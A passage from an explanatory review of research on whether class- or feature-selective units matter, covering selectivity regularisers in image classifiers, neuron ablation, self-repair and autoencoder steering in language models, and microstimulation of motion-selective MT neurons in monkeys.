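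Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest value of α that Leavitt and Morcos tried. At an α of 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. The researchers checked two less interesting explanations for the drop. The first was that the reward left many units in ResNet20 "dead", meaning that they never responded to anything, but accuracy still collapsed with a response function that prevents this. The second was that a unit can get a high selectivity index by staying silent for nearly every image, but most units in ResNet20 still responded to over 80% of images at a setting that lowered accuracy by 5%.

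The effect of penalising class selectivity also depended on the layer. A penalty in only the first three layers helped ResNet18 and made little difference to ResNet20. The same penalty in the last three layers improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, over a narrow range of α, and made ResNet20 worse. Class selectivity therefore seems more dispensable in early layers than in late ones.

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for these networks to classify images. The claim that it is not necessary is well supported, at least for the amount of selectivity that networks normally learn. But they use "sufficient" loosely. Their experiment shows that more selectivity does not improve accuracy, but this does not show that activating selective units fails to produce the right answer.

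### Selectivity in combinations of units

The penalty applies to units one at a time, so a network could avoid it by spreading selectivity across several units. Suppose one unit's response is 6 to cats and 5 to dogs, and another's is 5 to cats and 6 to dogs. Each has a selectivity index of only 0.09, but subtracting the second response from the first gives 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If each unit is one axis of a graph of the layer's activity, the selective direction lies between the axes, so researchers call this off-axis selectivity. If the penalty had only moved selectivity off-axis, the networks would still depend on selectivity.

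Leavitt and Morcos used two methods to test whether the penalty had only mixed the same signals differently across units. The first was canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of units in two networks that correlate best across the same images. It treats two layers as identical if one layer's activity is a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other's. They measured the distance between penalised and ordinary networks, and compared it with the distance between penalised networks that differed only in their random starting weights. If the penalty had only remixed the signals, the two distances should have been similar. The penalised networks were further from the ordinary ones than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18. The penalty therefore did more than remix the signals, although this test can't show that the change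 was in selectivity.

The second check measured selectivity itself, by searching each layer for the set of perpendicular directions with the highest average selectivity index. This maximum fell as the penalty increased, so the penalised networks had less selectivity in linear combinations of units as well as in single units.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was almost the same whatever the penalty, so the claim about off-axis selectivity holds only for the earlier layers. This difference is expected, because the output layer has to compute class scores from weighted sums of the activity that reaches it. The search also covered only linear combinations, and because it used an average over directions, it could have missed a few highly selective directions.

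A network could also lower its index by raising the baseline of its units, which loses no information. Adding 10 to responses of 9 and 1 reduces the index from 0.8 to 0.27, but the difference is still 8, and the next layer can subtract the constant. Both checks guard against this, because canonical correlation analysis ignores shifts, and in the second check the researchers subtracted each direction's lowest value before calculating the index. The penalty also had a similar effect on the units' precision scores, which depend only on how a unit's activations rank the images, so raising the baseline doesn't change them.

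### Selectivity early in training

If networks can do without most of their class selectivity, it is odd that they learn it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for an explanation in the training process. They used a larger network, a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (full passes through the training images), and divided its layers into four successive modules.

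Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch, within the first few thousand batches of images. It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules and settled at a lower level, but stayed high in the last module.

The researchers also removed units at different points in training, starting with the most selective. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later, while the effect of removing random units hardly changed. The trend was less clear in the second module. Even in the early epochs, though, removing selective units from these three modules did less damage than removing random ones.

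The stronger evidence comes from applying the penalty at different times. Ranadive and colleagues set α to −20, far stronger than the values Leavitt and Morcos found harmless, and applied it to the first three modules. With the penalty on from the start, the network learned much less well and was still worse than an unpenalised network after 60 epochs. When the penalty began after epoch 5, the network did almost as well as an unpenalised one, and starting it after the first epoch was also nearly harmless. These networks all ended up under the same penalty, so the lasting difference must come from what happened during the first epoch.

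Ranadive and colleagues leave open how early selectivity helps, but they speculate that selective units provide a crude shortcut at the start of training. A ResNet has skip connections, which let signals bypass layers. Early in training, activity in the first module closely resembled activity in the last, which suggests that the layers between were not yet transforming it much. A class-selective unit in an early layer could then influence the output almost directly, giving the network some correct answers to build on. Once the later layers had learned to combine features, they would no longer need early layers to signal classes.

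Two other findings make early selectivity look less essential. When the researchers applied the penalty for only the first four epochs, the network recovered by about epoch 20, so a network can learn the task without the early rise in selectivity if the penalty does not continue. With α at −1, applying the penalty from the start made little difference. The early harm might also come from the strength of the penalty. A network guessing at random among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9, and at an α of −20 a mean index of 0.35 would add another 7. Such a large extra term could disrupt the first steps of learning whatever property it targeted. An equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help to show whether the harm came from reduced selectivity or from the penalty's strength, but Ranadive and colleagues do not report one.

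Adding selectivity in the early epochs did not help either. Every positive α they tried made the network worse.

### Class selectivity, other features and the ordinary network

These experiments concern selectivity for classes. A network with no units selective for cats could still depend on units that respond to simpler features, as the ablation of orientation-tuned filters suggests. Researchers could in principle use the same penalty to reduce selectivity for a feature, but they would need to know which training images contain that feature.

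In their position paper on interpretability, Leavitt and Morcos propose a different test for features. If networks rely on single units that are selective for curves, ablating those units should reduce accuracy on round objects, and ablating more selective units should reduce it more. If networks rely on combinations of units, removing an off-axis direction that represents curves should reduce that accuracy more than removing single units. This test would compare the two kinds of code, but because it again relies on ablation, it can't show whether the network had to learn either one.

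A level of selectivity that is unnecessary for accuracy on ordinary test images may still be useful for something else. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, which found that reducing class selectivity made networks more robust to natural changes in images. Increasing it could make them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors.

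A further objection is that a network trained to work without selective units may work differently from an ordinary one, so its success does not show that an ordinary network can do without the selective units it has. The regulariser shows what networks need in order to learn a task. Ablation is still the more relevant experiment for finding what part selective units play in a particular trained network, despite its problems with redundancy. The late penalty in Ranadive and colleagues' study comes closer to testing this, since it starts with a network that has already developed selective units. But the network keeps training under the penalty and can reorganise, which an ablated network cannot.

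### Larger networks and newer training methods

Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results come only from image classifiers and might depend on the standard datasets they used. Ranadive and colleagues partly address this concern, since they used a larger network and dataset and the network still tolerated a strong penalty on selectivity after the first epoch, but both studies used convolutional networks.

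For language models, the closest experiment is by Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*. They penalised "monosemantic" neurons, which respond to a single recognisable feature, such as text in the programming language Python. To find them during training without labels, they scored how far each neuron's activation z was from its mean, relative to its variance S²:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{(z - \bar{z})^2}{S^2}$$

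They then added a small penalty on the highest-scoring 2% of activations in two middle layers. They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models built for research, at three sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Accuracy on three question-answering tests was roughly one percentage point higher than with ordinary training, a relative gain of about 2%.

This is weak evidence that language models are better off with fewer selective neurons. Wang and colleagues trained for only a tenth of the usual steps, and on one test, ARC-Challenge, every model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Dropout did as well as the new penalty in one of the six comparisons of average scores. The selectivity score measures how unusual an activation is, whatever its cause, so the penalty may work by restraining extreme activity in general. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025),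 a review of interpretability research, calls the question unsettled because another group found that monosemanticity is associated with greater model capacity.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) tried to make language models easier to understand by training them with most weights at zero, so that each neuron takes input from only a few others. The circuits that performed simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss. Greater sparsity made a model of a given size less capable, but making the model larger recovered some of that capability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method also needs much more computing power than normal training, and its benefits are hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse connections are not the same as selective units, so these results do not directly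 measure the drawbacks of selectivity.

Loverich (2026), in *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, instead assigned every hidden unit to a class before training. When the network misclassifies an image, or classifies it correctly by too small a margin, the learning rule strengthens the responses of units assigned to the correct class and weakens those of units assigned to the strongest wrong class. The resulting networks classified about 98.1% of MNIST digits and 80.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Networks organised around classes can therefore learn, but Loverich did not compare them with the same networks trained in the ordinary way, or measure how selective the units became. Classifying the photographs using only the total activity of each class's units in the first layer gave 11.2% accuracy, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Assigning a unit to a class evidently does not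 make it a detector for that class, at least in the first layer.

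## Selective neurons and features in language models

Language models have no fixed list of classes, so researchers define selectivity by some property of the text, such as the meaning of a word or the type of problem. Almost all current models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP block, a small network with one hidden layer, processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's list, which researchers call the residual stream. The model turns the final list into a probability for each possible next token. A "neuron" in this research is usually a hidden unit of an MLP block. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is easy to study, has about 37,000 of them.

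### The sentiment neuron and linguistic neurons

The sentiment neuron belonged to an older kind of network, and removing it gave an ambiguous result. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found that a classifier detected sentiment almost as well without the neuron, and sometimes better. A classifier that used 100 random neurons outperformed one that used the sentiment neuron alone, so other units held much of the same information. By contrast, in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers for linguistic properties such as parts of speech worked far better with only the top-ranked neurons than with only the bottom-ranked ones. But the ranking came from the classifiers' own weights, so this result is unsurprising. Both comparisons also measure the performance of classifiers that the researchers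 trained, so they do not show how the language model itself uses the neurons.

### Selective neurons against matched controls

More recent studies remove neurons from the language model itself and compare the damage with the damage from removing control groups. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied words with two unrelated senses, such as "bank". For each word, they calculated each neuron's d′ between sentences using one sense and sentences using the other. They called a neuron sense-selective if its d′ was above 2, and sense-blind if it was active but had a d′ below 0.5. Fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. They then fixed groups of neurons at their mean activity, in all layers at once but only at the word's position. Every group had the same number of neurons from each layer.

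In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating the sense-selective neurons shifted predictions three to five times as much as ablating sense-blind or random ones, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters. All the shifts were tiny, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 or less between the predictions before and after ablation. That is understandable, since each group had only about 50 of a layer's 3,000 to 20,000 neurons.

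Ait Hou and Hwa also tested whether the damage matched the preference, using 53 words in GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| Neurons ablated | Change in perplexity, sense A sentences | Change in perplexity, sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
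| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

They report that ablating selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. That figure appears to be an average over the two senses, and most of it comes from sense B. For sense A, ablating the selective neurons changed perplexity less than ablating random neurons did, and in the opposite direction, so only the result for sense B is convincing.

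Some of the "selective" neurons may also have qualified by chance. The researchers required only five sentences per sense. With so few, a neuron with no preference and normally distributed responses would reach a d′ of 2 slightly more than 1% of the time. Such neurons would dilute the effect of the truly selective ones.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for neurons selective for semantic roles (who did what to whom, when and where). In "the cat chased the mouse yesterday", the cat is the agent and "yesterday" gives the time. They searched for patterns of activity across neurons that separated the roles, and selected up to 20 neurons per layer that contributed most to those patterns. They trained a small output stage to find the answer to a question about a sentence, without changing the rest of the model, and then set the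 selected neurons to zero. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how well the words the model picks overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Parameters | Change in agent F1 without agent neurons | Change in time F1 without time neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | −8.3 | not given |
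| Pythia-160M | 160 million | −1.5 | not given |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Removing random neurons changed the scores by at most 0.4 points. Agent neurons therefore matter a good deal in the smallest models but hardly at all in larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi attribute this to the information being spread more widely in larger models. The time neurons in GPT-2 do not fit that explanation, because removing them did more damage in the larger model.

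The most surprising result came from the largest of the models that Griffiths and Musolesi trained themselves. When they removed the agent neurons before fine-tuning it on the task, agent F1 rose from 9.6 to 24.0. They suggest that the neurons had been interfering with the task. But this was a single run, and removing neurons selective for manner (how someone did something) raised the model's overall score by nearly as much as removing the agent neurons did. Chance differences in fine-tuning, or some general effect of removing neurons, could explain the gain.

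### Neurons that distinguish one task from other text

A neuron's selectivity for a task can predict its importance far better than its average activity does. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) presents a method for choosing training text, and tests it partly by removing neurons from Qwen3-1.7B. The researchers defined a neuron's impact on an input as the size of the neuron's output. They removed 25 neurons (28 according to the accompanying text), about 0.006% of the total, chosen in three ways. Removing the neurons with the highest average impact lowered accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks, by 0.3 points, and removing random neurons lowered it by 0.1. Removing the neurons whose impact differed most between random inputs and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, lowered it by 17.8 points.

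But the damage was not specific to HellaSwag. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by 14.0 points, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell by 34.3, from 36.3% to 2.0%. Three of the other five benchmarks had larger drops than HellaSwag. Comparing HellaSwag with random inputs may pick out neurons that the model needs for any meaningful text. Finding neurons specific to HellaSwag would require comparing it with the other benchmarks. The score also uses the raw difference in impact, without dividing by the spread as d′ does, so it favours neurons whose output is very large on some inputs.

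Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of a match in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, specialised for mathematics or programming. They scored each neuron by how much more strongly it responded to the model's specialist task than to ordinary questions and dialogue, divided by the spread of its responses. They then removed the same proportion of neurons from every layer.

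Removing the 10% of neurons with the highest scores destroyed performance on the specialist task. Removing the 10% with the lowest scores only reduced the larger mathematics model's accuracy from 94.5% to 92.2%. Removing the lowest 35% left it at 57.9%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 73.8%. In all four models, removing neurons at random did more damage than removing the least selective ones.

On ordinary questions and dialogue, the pattern was reversed: the models' answers stayed relatively close to the originals after losing the most task-selective neurons, and changed most after losing the least task-selective ones. This is what would be expected if neurons' task preferences predicted their effects, but the comparison is rough because Siam and colleagues measured accuracy on the specialist tasks and only similarity to the original answers on the others. They also did not test whether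 removing a model's mathematics neurons impairs its programming, so these neurons might respond to something both tasks share, such as symbols or step-by-step reasoning. In the larger models, a tenth of every layer is tens of thousands of neurons, so the result applies to a large group, not to single neurons.

### How reliably researchers can measure one neuron's importance

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, tested whether importance scores for single neurons are repeatable. The study used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that has about 251,000 MLP neurons and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Mishra defined a neuron's importance as the increase in the model's loss on the reasoning text when that neuron is removed. Mishra then calculated the scores separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings.

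| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The typical effect of removing one neuron was 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding errors alone could produce, so rankings of individual neurons by such scores mostly reflect noise. In the HellaSwag comparison, removing one neuron also changed the loss too little to distinguish from noise, so the researchers checked their impact score on groups of neurons with similar ranks. The groups' average impact had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in loss.

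Unreliable scores also limit what a comparison with selectivity can show. If the errors in two measures are random and independent, then

$$r_{observed} = r_{true}\sqrt{R_{sel}\,R_{imp}}$$

where R_sel and R_imp are the reliabilities of the selectivity and importance scores, from 0 to 1. A correlation of r between two halves implies a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for the full data. For Mishra's single neurons that is about 0.11. Even if selectivity predicted importance perfectly, and the selectivity scores contained no error, the observed correlation would be only about 0.33. For groups of 100 neurons it could reach about 0.94. The formula is only approximate for rankings, but it shows why a near-zero correlation for single neurons in a language model is weak evidence that selectivity and importance are unrelated. The image classifiers in earlier ablation studies had far fewer units with much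 larger effects, so the limit there is probably less severe.

For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra also compared the effect of removing the whole group with the sum of the neurons' individual effects. Removing the group increased the loss in 45 cases, yet the sum was negative in all 50, and usually about ten times as large in magnitude. Mishra attributes the difference to individual effects cancelling out, but the sum already includes any cancellation. Either the neurons interact, or the individual measurements share a small error in the same direction, which grows a hundredfold when they are added. The second explanation is plausible because all 50 sums were negative and the individual effects were smaller than rounding error. Mishra also reports that the method used to estimate single-neuron effects failed its validation against true ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

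These results come from one family of models and one set of school mathematics problems. They do little to weaken claims about large groups of neurons, such as the top 10% in the Qwen2.5 models. A claim that one particular neuron matters needs more support, and the researcher should show that the neuron's effect exceeds the numerical noise and recurs on new data. The effects of some exceptional neurons easily meet both conditions.

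### A few neurons whose removal collapses a model

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ranked neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, by activation size and masked them one by one. After they masked five units in one part of the MLP blocks, the model could no longer produce a description, and its perplexity for pictures of dogs rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. Masking four units was enough in the projection that writes each block's output into the residual stream. Masking the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

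These critical units do not seem to be selective for any kind of object. The same units were critical for all ten categories that Lu and colleagues tried, from dogs to sofas, and removing them also ruined the model's responses to text without an image. All of them were in the second or second-to-last layer. The researchers chose them because they were strongly active on every kind of picture, and did not calculate a selectivity score.

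The units in LLaVA may work like U3 in the three-unit model, which provided a constant baseline. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few values inside many language models are vastly larger than the rest and stay almost the same whatever the input. Setting these values to zero ruined the model's performance, but fixing them at their means made almost no difference. If the units in LLaVA are like this, they are necessary for nearly everything the model does but carry almost no information about the input. Repeating Lu and colleagues' experiment with the units fixed at their means would test this.

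A second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed only after losing between 1,000 and 14,400 units, depending on the category and the part of the MLP block. Lu and colleagues take this to mean it is more robust. However, they ranked its units by a different score, activation multiplied by the estimated sensitivity of the loss. InstructBLIP might also have a handful of critical units that ranked too low on this score.

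Attention heads, which are larger than single neurons, can be just as critical. When Mishra removed one head from the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 60.4% to 2.6%. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing one head lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 1.4%, but removing one of only three randomly chosen heads also lowered it by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from these tests, partly because the model may have lost the ability to write coherent text rather than the ability to reason.

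### Circuits that are necessary but not specific

Many researchers studying language models now look for circuits, sets of parts that together produce a behaviour. They usually test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also tested whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter from one example of a task to the next, and whether it is specific to its task.

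The researchers studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated how much the answer would change if a part of the model had the activity it has on a slightly altered prompt, and they selected the 10% of parts with the largest effects. The task's circuit consisted of the parts selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with single MLP neurons. They used two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

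Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent across examples. The task's circuit covered a median of 89% of each example's most important parts by EAP-IG and 78% by RelP. For most tasks, setting the circuit to zero did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and blocks. But the circuits were barely specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more, on average, than removing the circuit of one of the other five tasks. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points.

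Single neurons showed the reverse. Removing a task's own neurons reduced its accuracy far more than removing another task's, but the neurons in a task's circuit included only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a given example. Removing the few neurons that do recur still generally did more damage, relative to removing random sets of the same size, than removing the circuits of heads and blocks, although the effect was small for Boolean logic and for a task about identifying names.

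The models may still have specialised parts at a smaller scale, despite the lack of specificity at the larger one. MLP blocks made up about 4% of the parts in one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, but up to 41% of a circuit. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and removing all of them will affect almost any task, even if different neurons serve different tasks. Whether a language model looks modular, with separate parts for separate tasks, therefore depends on the size of the parts being studied.

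The circuit found also depends on the method, and in this comparison the method mattered more than the task. On a scale from 0 (no parts in common) to 1 (identical), the circuits of heads and blocks that the two methods found for the same task scored 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks scored 0.56.

Li and Subramani chose the neurons by their estimated effect, not by what activated them, so these experiments do not test selectivity directly. The experiments do show that neurons can have specific effects, which is necessary for inferring a neuron's effect from its preference.

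### Self-repair

Ablation can underestimate a part's normal role because later layers react to its absence. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, though it is more commonly known as self-repair.

Researchers can measure how much later parts of a transformer compensate when an earlier part is removed. Since every part adds its output to the residual stream, they can calculate how much that output contributes directly to the score of the correct next token, then compare this with how much the score falls when the part is removed. Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. Later parts have made up the other 1.5. A standard ablation would therefore make the head seem fairly unimportant, despite its direct contribution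 in the intact model.

Self-repair differs from the redundancy of the identical twins in the three-unit model, because the later parts change their activity when something is missing.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes as the models processed ordinary text. They found that self-repair, in which later parts of the model compensate for the missing head, was common but incomplete and varied greatly from one prompt to the next. On some prompts the later parts overcorrected, so the model did better without the head.

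They identified two mechanisms. One is normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model calculates its predictions. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, this step enlarges everything that remains, including other evidence for the correct token. The other is a small number of MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when that output is removed, which offsets some of the loss.

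Neither mechanism requires a backup system that evolved to handle damage, and normalisation would respond in the same way to any change in the size of the stream. A researcher can measure a head's direct contribution by removing it while holding all later parts at their usual activity, but has to let those parts react to find out what the model would lose if the head failed. Self-repair might help explain why removing selective neurons often has less effect in larger models, but neither Ait Hou and Hwa nor Griffiths and Musolesi tested this.

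### Features that detect a concept but do not produce it

Many neurons in language models respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers therefore often study features, which are directions in a layer's activity that combine many neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns these directions by rewriting the activity x as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

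Here b is a constant, f_i(x) is how active feature i is, and d_i is its direction. To drive a feature, or "steer" the model with it, the experimenter adds a multiple of d_i to x and lets the model continue.

In this formula, f_i determines which text activates the feature, while the effect of driving it depends on d_i and on what later layers do with that direction. The autoencoder is trained only to make the sum match x, so a feature that is active for text about the sea need not make the model write about the sea when driven.

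Labels can be misleading even about what activates a feature. Researchers usually get these labels by asking a language model to describe the text on which a feature is most active. Ait Hou and Hwa examined a GPT-2 feature whose label referred to intensifying adjectives and adverbs "describing sound or scale". The feature was active on 47.5% of inputs and responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell".

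In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested feature descriptions in two ways. For the input test, they checked whether text written to fit a description activated the feature. For the output test, they checked whether a judge could match the description to text that the model wrote while they amplified the feature. Descriptions based on activating text often failed the output test. Descriptions based on the tokens that a feature makes more likely did better on it, and combining the two kinds gave the best results on both tests.

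In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) turned the same distinction into two scores for each feature. Both use the tokens that the feature's direction promotes most strongly when it is fed straight into the model's final step. The input score measures how closely these match the tokens that activate the feature. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises their probability and rank in the model's actual predictions. Few features scored highly on both. When the researchers discarded features with low output scores, steering worked two to three times as well.

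The earlier *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of making two Gemma 2 models write about a given concept while still following instructions fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while driving the matching autoencoder feature scored about 0.17. But the benchmark matched features to concepts using labels based on the text that activated them, so the low score shows that a feature's preference is a poor guide to its effect when driven. Autoencoder features can still be useful for steering, since Arad and colleagues got much better results from the same kind of feature by choosing features for their effect.

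The output score measures whether particular words become more likely, so it could miss a feature that affects grammar or tone, or one that has an effect only in combination with others. Like the sentiment neuron, a feature with a high score is sufficient to produce its effect only in context.

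## Stimulating and silencing motion-selective neurons in area MT

Since the late 1980s, physiologists have done experiments on monkeys that resemble driving a feature in a language model. They stimulate or silence clusters of MT neurons with a known preferred direction while a monkey judges which way something is moving. MT is unusually well suited to predicting the effect of these interventions from the neurons' preferred direction, so exceptions there matter more than they would in a less orderly area.

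### Columns and the random-dot task

In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) chose MT because more than 90% of its neurons are selective for direction and neurons with similar preferences lie together in columns. The preferred direction shifts in an orderly way from one column to the next, so the columns for each point in the visual field cover all directions. The experimenter can therefore predict how a small current in the middle of a column should change the monkey's judgement.

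The monkey watches a cloud of dots in a circular window. Some of the dots, the signal, move together in one direction, while the rest, the noise, reappear at random positions. Motion coherence is the percentage of signal dots. At 0% coherence, the monkey can only guess. The monkey keeps its eyes on a central point for a second or two, then reports one of two opposite directions by looking at one of two targets. It gets a drink if it is right.

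Experimenters place the window over the receptive field, the part of the visual field where stimuli affect the neurons under study. The dots move in the neurons' preferred direction or in the opposite direction, called the null direction.

A psychometric curve plots how often the monkey chooses the preferred direction at each coherence, with motion in the null direction counted as negative. The curve is S-shaped, rising from near 0% for strong null motion, through about 50% when there is no net motion, to nearly 100% for strong preferred motion. A flatter curve means poorer discrimination, and a sideways shift means a bias towards one answer. The threshold is the coherence at which the monkey is right on 82% of trials.

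Newsome and colleagues calculated a similar curve for each of 60 neurons. At each coherence, they calculated how often a randomly picked response to preferred motion would exceed one to null motion. This gives the accuracy of an imaginary observer who compares the neuron's response with that of an otherwise identical neuron that prefers the opposite direction. One neuron had a threshold of 4.4% coherence, slightly better than the monkey's 6.1% on the same trials. For 76% of the neurons, the threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's.

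A single MT neuron therefore often carries roughly as much information about the dots' motion as the monkey's choices reflect. Since many neurons respond to the same dots, this suggests that their signals are highly redundant.

### Stimulation as added motion

In the first stimulation experiments, Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed a current of 10 microamperes (µA) through the electrode on a random half of the trials, for as long as the dots were visible. They used sites where the preferred direction stayed constant over at least 150 micrometres (µm) of the electrode's path.

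They measured the effect with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the choices. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing the preferred direction is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 E)}}$$

where C is the coherence, E is 1 on trials with current and 0 on the others, and the β values come from the data. The current then has the same effect as adding β₂/β₁ percentage points of coherence in the preferred direction. If β₁ is 0.15 and β₂ is 1.155, for example, the current is equivalent to 7.7 points of coherence. A monkey with no bias of its own would choose the preferred direction on 76% of trials with no net motion, instead of 50%.

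The researchers tested 62 sites in three monkeys. The current significantly biased the monkey's choices at 30 of them, and at 29 of those the bias was toward the preferred direction. Chance would produce about three significant results among 62, with no consistent direction. In two examples, the current had the same effect as adding 7.7 and 20.1 points of coherence. The larger effect is more than three times the monkey's threshold in the recording example.

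Neither a reaction to the feel of the current nor a direct effect on eye movements explains these results well. The monkeys earned drinks for reporting the actual motion of the dots, so they sometimes missed a drink when they followed the current. The preferred directions and target positions also varied widely between sites, so the current did not simply push the eyes in one direction.

Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer as soon as they were ready. Stimulation led them to choose the preferred direction more often and more quickly, and it slowed choices of the opposite direction. We would expect this if the current added evidence for the preferred direction while the monkey was still deciding.

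With only two possible answers, it is hard to tell whether the electrical signal combines with the visual signal or replaces it on some trials. Later experimenters therefore let monkeys report any direction around a circle. *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment* simulates this task with a model network and follows the original protocol of showing dots at 80% coherence in one of eight directions.

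Suppose the dots move right with a strength of 2 and the current adds upward motion with a strength of 1. The monkey should report a direction about 27 degrees above rightward if the brain adds the two signals as vectors, and exactly rightward if only the stronger signal counts. The monkeys' reports showed that neurons with widely different preferred directions can jointly shape a judgement, which is evidence against a readout that always uses only the strongest signal.

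### How much tissue the current affects

Earlier measurements suggested that a 10 µA current directly activates neurons within about 85 µm of the electrode tip. At typical cortical densities, a sphere of that radius (about 0.0026 mm³) would contain a hundred or more neurons. The current can also excite fibres passing through from elsewhere, and the neurons it activates can excite others. All these results therefore concern clusters of neurons rather than single neurons.

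Two observations by Newsome and colleagues suggest that the effect was still fairly local. In one electrode track, the preferred direction reversed abruptly, and stimulating two sites only 250 µm apart, on either side of the reversal, biased the monkey's judgments in opposite directions. When the researchers moved the dots away from the receptive field of the stimulated neurons, the effect shrank greatly or disappeared.

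Stronger currents made the effect less specific. In *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of stimulation in visual cortex, Cicmil and Krug (2015) report that raising the current to 80 µA eliminated the directional bias and made the monkeys worse at the task. A strong current probably spreads into columns that prefer other directions, so their signals partly cancel and add noise. Murasugi, Salzman and Newsome (1993) studied the effects of pulse strength and frequency.

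An experimenter who used only the stronger current might therefore conclude that MT matters for motion perception but that its neurons' preferences do not predict the effects of stimulating them. The size of the perturbation has to match the scale on which preferences are organised.

### Similar direction tuning, different effects

Stimulation had no significant effect at about half of the sites in the first experiments, even though the researchers had chosen the sites for their direction tuning. Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues continued these experiments in *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (1992), using the same kind of near-threshold motion display. Neither study accounted for the neurons' depth preferences.

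Most MT neurons are also selective for binocular disparity, the small difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images, which the brain uses to judge depth. DeAngelis and Newsome (2004), in *Perceptual “Read-Out” of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, asked whether disparity tuning affects how much a site contributes to judgements of direction. They stimulated 102 sites in three monkeys with 20 µA. All the sites had strong direction tuning, and the researchers chose them without regard to their disparity tuning. They then measured each site's disparity tuning with an index:

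$$DTI = \frac{R_{max} - R_{min}}{R_{max} - S}$$

R_max and R_min are the responses to the most and least effective disparities, and S is the activity without a stimulus. An index near 0 means depth has little effect on the response, and an index near 1 means the site responds strongly at some depths and hardly at all at others. The dots always appeared at a depth that evoked a nearly maximal response.

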